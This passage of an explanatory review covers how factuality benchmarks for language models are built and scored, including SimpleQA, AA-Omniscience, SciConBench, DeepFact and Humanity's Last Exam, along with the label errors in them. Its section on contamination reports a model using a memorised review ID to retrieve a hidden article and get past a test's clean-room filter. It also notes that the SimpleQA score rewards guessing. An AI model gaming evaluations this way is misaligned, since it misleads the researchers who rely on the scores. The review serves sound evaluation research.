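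The instruction "Do not infer" is also stricter than the test. Taken literally, it would forbid implicitly supported sentences, which make up 13% of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' data. The document entails these sentences, so a good entailment judge should accept them.

Obedience is still worth measuring for documents such as contracts, where a reader may want no additions, even true ones.

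## What does ground truth prepared by experts add?

Benchmarks with ground truth compare a model's output with the right answer, so they can reveal omissions. Atomic-fact and faithfulness scores mostly miss these because they start from what the model wrote.

Some of these benchmarks ask questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date. Others provide a reference text or a list of required facts for a long answer. Experts, such as doctors and professional fact-checkers, prepared only some of the answers. Annotators with no special knowledge of the subject prepared others, and a few benchmarks have a language model write the answers from official documents.

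### Questions with one short answer

SimpleQA is the best-known benchmark of this kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI built it. They are a different team from the one that built SAFE. The benchmark has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

An annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. Each question had to have only one correct answer, which could not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is too ambiguous because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so the annotator would have to ask for the city or the company. The annotator also read four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at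 least one of those answers was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

ChatGPT compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader about only two. The grader is this reliable because it doesn't have to split up text or find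 evidence.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more problems with the questions themselves. Of these questions, 119 asked when some Colombian municipality was founded, while others had wrong answers or sources that contradicted each other. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked how the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed as they did so. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

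| Change | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
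| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Resolving the conflicts and accepting ranges raised the same model's score by 4.4 points, so some of its apparent errors were faults in the benchmark. For instance, the original grader required numbers to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, whereas the new version accepts any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe. The last step removed easy questions, which lowered the score again, so the first and last figures look similar.

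When several questions were alike, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. A score of 55.6% therefore measures performance on obscure questions chosen for their difficulty, not the chance that an everyday answer is right.

### Scoring "I don't know"

SimpleQA's combined score gives some credit for abstaining, but not enough to discourage guessing. If a model gets c answers right and i wrong out of n questions, the harmonic mean simplifies to

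score = 2c ÷ (n + c + i)

This has the same form as F1@K, so a guess also raises the expected score here whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 19% chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer subtracts nine points, the chance of being right has to be above 90%.

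The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for two of the models in their original test:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Combined score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | −7.2 |

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, adopts the one-point penalty. The first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and people reviewed them. The agent also revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent rewrote it as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. To keep the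 test hard, the researchers tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to choose the final set.

Models have to answer from memory, without web access, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts each response into one of four categories. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth category is for responses that give no answer. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the formulas are

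accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The last formula leaves out the correct answers, which makes this hallucination rate easy to misread. Suppose two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses at all the others and gets them wrong, while the other usually abstains:

| | Model that always guesses | Model that often abstains |
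|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | −20 | 25 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 60% | 27% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 25% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 60 questions that each model failed to answer correctly. It describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model with 95 right answers and five wrong ones would also have a hallucination rate of 100%. In the first published results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The two add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions, which is 81% of the 61% it didn't get right.

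A low hallucination rate doesn't indicate knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list in June 2026, at 1%. The Omniscience Index is harder to game, but a model that never answered anything would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to this, since all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions.

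Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, fixed errors and added new questions, so scores aren't comparable with the first version. The Omniscience Index is now called the Net Score. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

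| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its Net Score was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which means a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon came first on Net Score because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three for Net Score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

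Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it argued that models should never make up facts, although failed attempts can be useful in other work, such as programming. Setting the penalty at one point is still a matter of judgment. Someone who can't check the answers would want a larger penalty, which would increase Carbon's lead. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1.

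### A reference for a long answer

Cochrane reviews are systematic reviews in which experts gather the relevant studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a paragraph on what the evidence shows. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned these reviews into a benchmark called SciConBench in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* A language model rewrites each review's objectives as a question, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and grows every month as new reviews appear.

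To score an AI system's conclusion, Jung and colleagues split it and the reviewers' conclusion into atomic facts. For precision, a judge checks each of the AI system's facts against the review, with an extra penalty for contradictions. For recall, the judge checks whether the AI system's conclusion supports each of the reviewers' facts.

precision = (supported facts ÷ all the AI system's facts) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all the AI system's facts)

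recall = reviewers' facts that the AI system's conclusion supports ÷ all the reviewers' facts

Suppose a review concludes that a drug shortens headaches, that it causes nausea and that nobody has tested it on children. An AI system writes that the drug shortens headaches and has no side effects. One of its two facts is supported and the other is contradicted, so precision is ½ × (1 − ½), or 25%. It covers one of the review's three facts, so recall is 33%. Checking the AI system's statements could reveal the error about side effects, but the reference is needed to see that it left out the lack of testing on children.

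Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on 268 reviews published after those systems' training data ended. Some could search the web freely. In a "clean room" version of the test, a filter hid Cochrane's own pages, other pages that gave away the review and anything published after it. The table shows F1:

| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 50.8% | 33.7% |
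| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.2% | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 21.3% | 19.4% |

When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, they scored 95%, so the scoring method doesn't explain the systems' low results. Newer models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol reaching 41.1% in the clean room.

The systems missed between 55% and 85% of the reviewers' facts. Between 45% and 84% of the systems' conclusions contradicted the review at least once, often by reversing a treatment's effect or overstating the quality of the evidence. In 18 of 20 cases that the researchers examined closely, the system went wrong when combining its sources rather than when finding them. OpenEvidence, a service that many American clinicians use, did best among the consumer products, with an F1 of 52.2%, but about half of its conclusions contradicted the review.

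The contradictions are stronger evidence of error than the low precision, since correct background also counts as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it. Jung and colleagues hide the review in the clean room to test whether a system could reach the conclusion itself. That is a narrower skill than most people need. If a patient asks about a treatment, finding the Cochrane review and reporting it accurately is an excellent way to answer.

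Experts can also supply a list of required points instead of a reference text. OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Such lists work well for detecting omissions, but they only cover false statements that the experts anticipated. Artificial Analysis addresses this problem in its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, where each task has 44 to 90 criteria. One model looks for false statements in the finished work, and another checks each suspected error against the case documents. If a serious error remains, the task scores zero, even if the work meets every criterion.

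### Expected answers to citizens' questions

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, apply the same idea to questions about British government services, such as benefits, tax and immigration. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions with expected answers. They used a language model, Qwen 2.5, rather than experts to generate both from 2,781 pages of the government website gov.uk, and had it imitate the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. The expertise is in the government's text, so the benchmark's quality depends on how accurately the model interpreted that text.

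Scoring follows the FActScore pattern, except that the judge checks each claim against the expected answer instead of a whole website. A government page often contains rules for many different people, and the expected answer includes only those that apply to the person asking. The researchers use F1@K and set K to the number of facts in the expected answer. K therefore depends on the question, which avoids the arbitrary choice of K in LongFact.

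F1@K measures omissions less well than the Cochrane comparison, though, because it counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Suppose an expected answer has five facts and a model gives only three of them, but states two of those twice in different words. The model's answer has five supported claims, so its recall is 100% even though two facts are missing. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by going through the reference facts one at a time.

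The results suggest that this happens often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average F1@K, 87%, and its answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers. Its median score was 92%, which requires at least 86% of an answer's claims to count as supported. Many claims must therefore have matched the same few facts, or the judge, a small Llama model, accepted too many claims. However, Majithia and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of outputs.

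Average scores also don't show how uneven the answers were. GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested on 500 questions, had a median of 96% but a mean of only 81%, because most of its answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor. The researchers detect abstentions first and leave them out of the accuracy score. None of the 11 models abstained on more than 2% of questions, even under an unusually broad definition that includes answers that only correct a mistaken assumption in the question. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's grader was often inconsistent on similar cases, such as partial refusals and responses that challenged the question.

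### Asking the same questions every day

All these benchmarks rely on automatic judges, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used human judges. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its team prepared benchmark answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and annotated the chatbots' responses by hand.

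Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the project applies the editorial standards the charity uses for claims by public figures. Factuality is one of five criteria. The others are transparency about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency over time, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

The chatbots gave accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An atomic-fact score can miss this kind of error, because a page about England will support a claim that is wrong for Scotland. A fact-checker who knows that the rules differ can say so in the benchmark answer and notice when a chatbot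 leaves it out.

When Full Fact repeated its questions, it also found that some answers changed from day to day. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer to a question altogether. Asking each question only once would probably miss this. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in seven, a single test has a six-in-seven chance of recording it as right, while ten weeks of daily tests should catch about ten wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on some models and found that the models' total scores barely moved, but a total over thousands of questions can stay the same while individual answers change.

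Full Fact's results cover only 22 questions, all about one country, so they can't show how often a chatbot is wrong in general. They are more useful as a description of how chatbots go wrong.

### The costs of fixed answers

Careful human work is expensive, and the size of the benchmarks reflects this:

| Benchmark | Where the reference answers come from | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Professional fact-checkers | 22 |
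| SimpleQA Verified | Annotators, with corrections by researchers | 1,000 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | An automated agent using authoritative publications | 3,000 |
| SimpleQA | Two annotators per question | 4,326 |
| SciConBench | Authors of Cochrane reviews | 9,214 |
| CitizenQuery-UK | A language model using gov.uk pages | 22,066 |

SciConBench is the exception, with thousands of answers by experts, but only because the reviewers had already written them for another purpose. Even there, the doctors who labelled facts to test the automatic judge needed about six minutes for each one. The types of question covered are also limited. SimpleQA includes only questions with a single undisputed answer, and Wei and colleagues say it remains unknown whether models that do well on these also write accurate long texts.

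Answers also go out of date. SimpleQA avoids this by excluding questions whose answers might change, which rules out many things people want to know, such as the current rate of a benefit. CitizenQuery includes such questions, but after a rule changes, a model that gives the new, correct answer will lose marks. Majithia and colleagues expect parts of their dataset to go out of date almost as soon as it is published and are working on a system to update it.

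Published questions can also end up in the data that companies use to train new models, which raises scores without making the models more accurate in general. Keeping some questions private helps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes FACTS Parametric, a test of difficult questions with answers in Wikipedia, which keeps 1,052 of its 2,104 questions private. Artificial Analysis compares results on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on both, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so a larger gap later would suggest that models had trained on the public questions. Jung and colleagues instead used only reviews newer than the models' training data, which left them with 268 out of about 9,100.

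A model that can search the web may not need to have seen the answer in training. Every SimpleQA question has supporting web pages, and about 3,500 questions have Wikipedia among their sources. Haas and colleagues therefore intend their version for models without search, which makes it a test of memory, although many people now use chatbots that look things up. The clean room allows searching but tries to hide the answer, and it isn't completely secure. During one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a review's identification number, which it had memorised in training, to request the hidden article from a medical database. Jung and colleagues blocked that route, but earlier versions of a review sometimes have different titles and can still get past the filter.

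## How reliable are the human labels behind these measures?

Researchers test automatic judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels, and they score models against answers that people wrote or approved. Both practices count any disagreement with the human as an error, even though the human is sometimes wrong and some claims have no clear verdict.

### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose a checker never makes a mistake, and researchers test it on claims of which 10% have the wrong label. It scores 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A less accurate checker that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100%.

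If a checker is right about a share a of the claims, a share e of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, then with two possible verdicts

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The last term covers claims where the checker and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. If e is 10%, a perfect checker scores 90% and a checker that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so label errors also shrink the measured gap between them from 10 points to 8.

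The effect on balanced accuracy can be much larger, because most claims in a typical test are supported. Take 1,000 claims, 900 of them truly supported, and assume that annotators mislabel 5% of each kind:

| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 900 supported claims | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unsupported claims | 5 | 95 |

A perfect checker accepts 855 of the 860 claims labelled supported, or 99%, and rejects only 95 of the 140 labelled unsupported, or 68%, so its balanced accuracy is 84%. The best judges in the original LLM-AggreFact test scored about 75%, but the score alone can't show how much of the shortfall was due to labelling errors.

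### Careless or debatable?

For a tenth of the FActScore biographies, Min and colleagues had two annotators label the same facts. The annotators agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. The researchers then sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | 21% | Whether Gerhard Fischer, who commercialised the metal detector but didn't invent it, is "an inventor" |
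| Subjective claim | 21% | Whether the actor Chadwick Boseman became a "pioneer" |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | Missing that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which is in a table on the England team's page |
| Likely but not stated | 16% | Whether Leach has "since" joined the England Test team, when the date he joined is unclear |
| How strict to be | 11% | Whether a building was Edmonton's first with a LEED environmental certificate, when Wikipedia says the first with LEED Gold |
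| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | The start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador |
| Two people confused | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

Average agreement was 91%. About 70% of the disagreements were debatable and 21% were plain mistakes, so about 6% of all the facts were open to debate and about 2% were affected by mistakes. More careful annotators would fix the mistakes, but settling the debatable cases would require more detailed rules, such as whether producing one music video makes Boseman "a producer". A different set of rules would give a different score. Biographies contain few debatable claims, so the share is probably higher for most other subjects.

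Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. If both annotators had overlooked the table with Leach's batting style, they would have agreed on the wrong label, and checking their disagreements would not have revealed the error. To find shared mistakes, researchers need claims whose correct labels they already know.

### Experts checking their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on deep research reports, which are long documents that AI systems write after searching the web and combining many sources. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, each of whom had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would check. Each expert wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports in response. The expert then picked the one report from each system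 that they felt most confident about checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which at three per expert implies only five experts.

The experts labelled about 40 claims per report. The sample favoured claims that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged. Almost a quarter of the labelled claims were hidden tests whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The experts knew that their batches contained tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

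To make unsupported hidden claims, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and introduced errors like those they had seen AI systems make. In one sentence, they swapped two citations, so each paper was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main factor. For supported hidden claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation and checked that the source entailed each one, first with a language model and then themselves.

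Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They had reported high confidence in their labels.

The 60.8% mainly measures how many planted errors the experts noticed, because most of the hidden claims were unsupported. Huang and colleagues give the ratio of supported to unsupported claims as one to four, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. The published counts are more lopsided, with 120 altered claims out of 143, which raises that score to 84%. The experts labelled 87 claims correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 errors (64 to 87), depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they also got right. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the errors.

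The experts may have been much more accurate on ordinary claims. Of the other claims in the test set, 27% were unsupported. Experts who recognised 21 of the 23 supported claims and 66 of the 120 errors would score 61% on the hidden claims but just over 80% on that more typical mix. They would still accept almost half of the errors, which are the most important claims for a factuality benchmark to identify.

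The hidden labels seem sound. When the experts later saw how the researchers had made these claims, they confirmed 99.3% of the labels. Huang and colleagues attribute the experts' errors to the size of the task. A report can contain hundreds of claims, a difficult claim can take hours to check, and in a pilot study annotators' attention faded over long sessions. Adding a second expert helped less than expected, because a second expert from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first.

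### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues propose letting the labels change. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts with the experts' own labels and then repeats four steps:

1. A checking agent, a language model that can search for evidence in several stages, gives a verdict and reasons for every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, the agent submits its evidence as a challenge.
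3. An auditor, here the expert, compares the agent's reasons with those for the existing label and accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the agent against that version.

They ran three audits after the experts' first round, each with a stronger agent:

| Round | Agent the experts audited | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
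|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling. Reviewing fewer disputes takes less time but improves accuracy less. In a simulation based on the same data, reviewing a random quarter of the disputes in each round brought the final accuracy to 76.2%, while reviewing three-quarters brought it to 89.5%.

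DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own agent. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document for details the summary left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. The table compares it with other checkers on the final labels. All used GPT-4.1 except where noted.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
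| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so the bottom four did worse than a checker that accepted everything. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims and VeriScore 37.0%. Both rely on search snippets, which rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. The comparison also counted a sentence as unsupported if any fact in it failed, which disadvantages methods that split sentences into many facts. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted 98.9% of the supported claims, but a third of everything it accepted was unsupported.

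DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over the others because its own challenges had helped shape the labels in the last two audits. That probably doesn't explain its whole lead over SAFE. Even if 9% of all the labels were wrong, as on the hidden claims, and every error favoured DeepFact-Eval over SAFE, correcting them would cut the lead from 27.5 points to about nine. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to an agent's habits, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

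### Corrected or persuaded?

An expert who changes a label after reading a model's reasons may have learned something or may simply have found the argument convincing. The hidden claims make it possible to tell these apart. The first audit turned out as follows:

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Hidden claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
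| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Most of the experts' changes to their verdicts were corrections. They adopted the agent's verdict in 80% of the cases where doing so would correct an error, but in only 17% of those where it would introduce one. If they had copied the agent every time, they would have scored 73% instead of 80%.

Some of the improvement may still have other causes. The experts never rechecked their labels without an agent, so the experiment can't show how much a second look alone would have helped. Because most hidden claims were false, anything that made the experts more suspicious would also have raised their score. Only 23 hidden claims were supported, so the test would barely register an increase in wrongly rejected true claims.

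The 16 claims that both the expert and the agent got wrong show a limit of the procedure. An audit starts only when the two disagree, so an error they share stays in the benchmark until a different agent challenges it.

Hiding the agent's verdict from the experts is a stronger safeguard against persuasion. Huang and colleagues did this when they examined disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and the labels in existing datasets. Experts relabelled 30 disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing the original label or the agent's verdict, and their labels matched the agent's on 28. The agent's arguments can't have persuaded them, although they could use search engines and language models.

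The results for SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts, were less favourable to the agent. It disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the researchers found that the abstract didn't justify the label. For example, the dataset counts "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the abstract found no convincing link only for common variants of the gene. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's explanation with the agent's without knowing which was which. They could decide only ten cases, and preferred the agent's explanation in four of them.

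Huang and colleagues estimate from this that the agent's real accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, up from 84.6%. Their estimate counts all 12 unjustified labels in the agent's favour, along with 40% of the other disputes, but a label can be right even if the evidence attached to it is poor. Counting only the four cases that the agent won in the blind comparison gives 86.7%.

On Factcheck-Bench, the agent's verdicts differed from 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers attributed 32 of these differences to likely problems with the labels. One label marks as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Another marks as false the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s, which is a matter of opinion.

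In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the faithfulness of news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave its reasons and quoted the first unsupported words it found. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 cases in QAGS-C where the models and the original label did not all agree, and the first 100 of 242 such cases in SummEval. The reviewers were not blinded and could see the original label and both models' reasons.

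When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS-C and 55 of 63 for SummEval. The new labels raised both models' measured accuracy:

| Model and dataset | Original labels | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | About 91.0% |
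| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | About 90.7% |

The SummEval figures are estimates that assume the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

The adjudicators often disagreed with the models, rejecting 11 of the 12 verdicts in QAGS-C that only GPT-5 Mini gave. Their decisions seem to have depended on whether a model pointed to an error. Across both datasets, they agreed in 72 of the 78 cases where one or both models challenged a label by quoting unsupported words, but in only 28 of the 63 where the challenge was that a summary contained no error.

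A quoted error is easy to check against the article, so this pattern could reflect good evidence. It could also arise because a specific accusation is hard to dismiss, especially in borderline cases where the sentence needs some outside knowledge. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that seeing the models' reasons can influence adjudicators, but they didn't use hidden claims with known answers to measure the effect.

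The procedure also favoured the models in two ways. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, a majority vote decided the final label, and the two models had two of the five votes. The review also left out every summary on which both models agreed with the original label, so it could find labels that had unfairly lowered a model's score, but not errors that the label and both models shared. The original labels probably understated the models' accuracy, but by less than the table suggests.

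### Errors in expert answer sets

Answers that experts write in advance contain errors too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, and estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. Reviewers of the submitted questions did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

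Some subjects have higher error rates. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that published literature conflicted with about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions that it checked.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the answer depended on unstated assumptions. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Others corrected wrong answers, including one to a question about a method in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the larger model would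 accept a proposal if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%.

The table gives scores on the exam's text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
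|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The models gained 8 to 12 points overall, but their order stayed the same. The size of the gains implies that the researchers changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the share of items with wrong answers is smaller than that. The reviewers also had frontier models' attempts at the questions as evidence, which raises the same concern about persuasion, although experts made the final decisions.

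The way makers of very hard benchmarks choose questions raises the share with wrong official answers. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong official answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. Discarding every question the models get right leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so this filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

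SimpleQA's questions went through a similar selection, but short answers are easier to verify, and its makers estimate that only about 3% of the questions are faulty. More may be doubtful, since Haas and colleagues removed 12% of their remaining questions at the step where they dealt with conflicting sources. Such conflicts don't always mean the answer is wrong, so both figures can be right.

If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it would score about 85% if every reference answer that experts dispute were wrong. A model that scored well above either limit would probably have learned that benchmark's mistakes.

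## How does the choice of knowledge source change the verdict on a model?

Even an error-free judge can only check whether its knowledge source supports a claim, so the same text can score well against one source and badly against another. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) measured how large this difference can be for medical answers. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A Llama model rewrote each doctor's reply, explaining unclear terms and adding sympathetic remarks without changing the advice. They then scored these answers in 12 ways, combining three methods of splitting answers into claims with four knowledge sources.

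Two of the four sources were language models, GPT-4o and the medical model OpenBioLLM, which relied on what they had learned in training. The third was the doctor's original reply. The fourth was a collection of medical literature, including research papers and textbooks, from which a search program retrieved five passages for each claim.

| Splitting method | GPT-4o's memory | OpenBioLLM's memory | Doctor's reply | Medical literature |
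|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| VeriScore's | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |
| MedScore's | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |

The same answers therefore scored anywhere from 32% to 95%.

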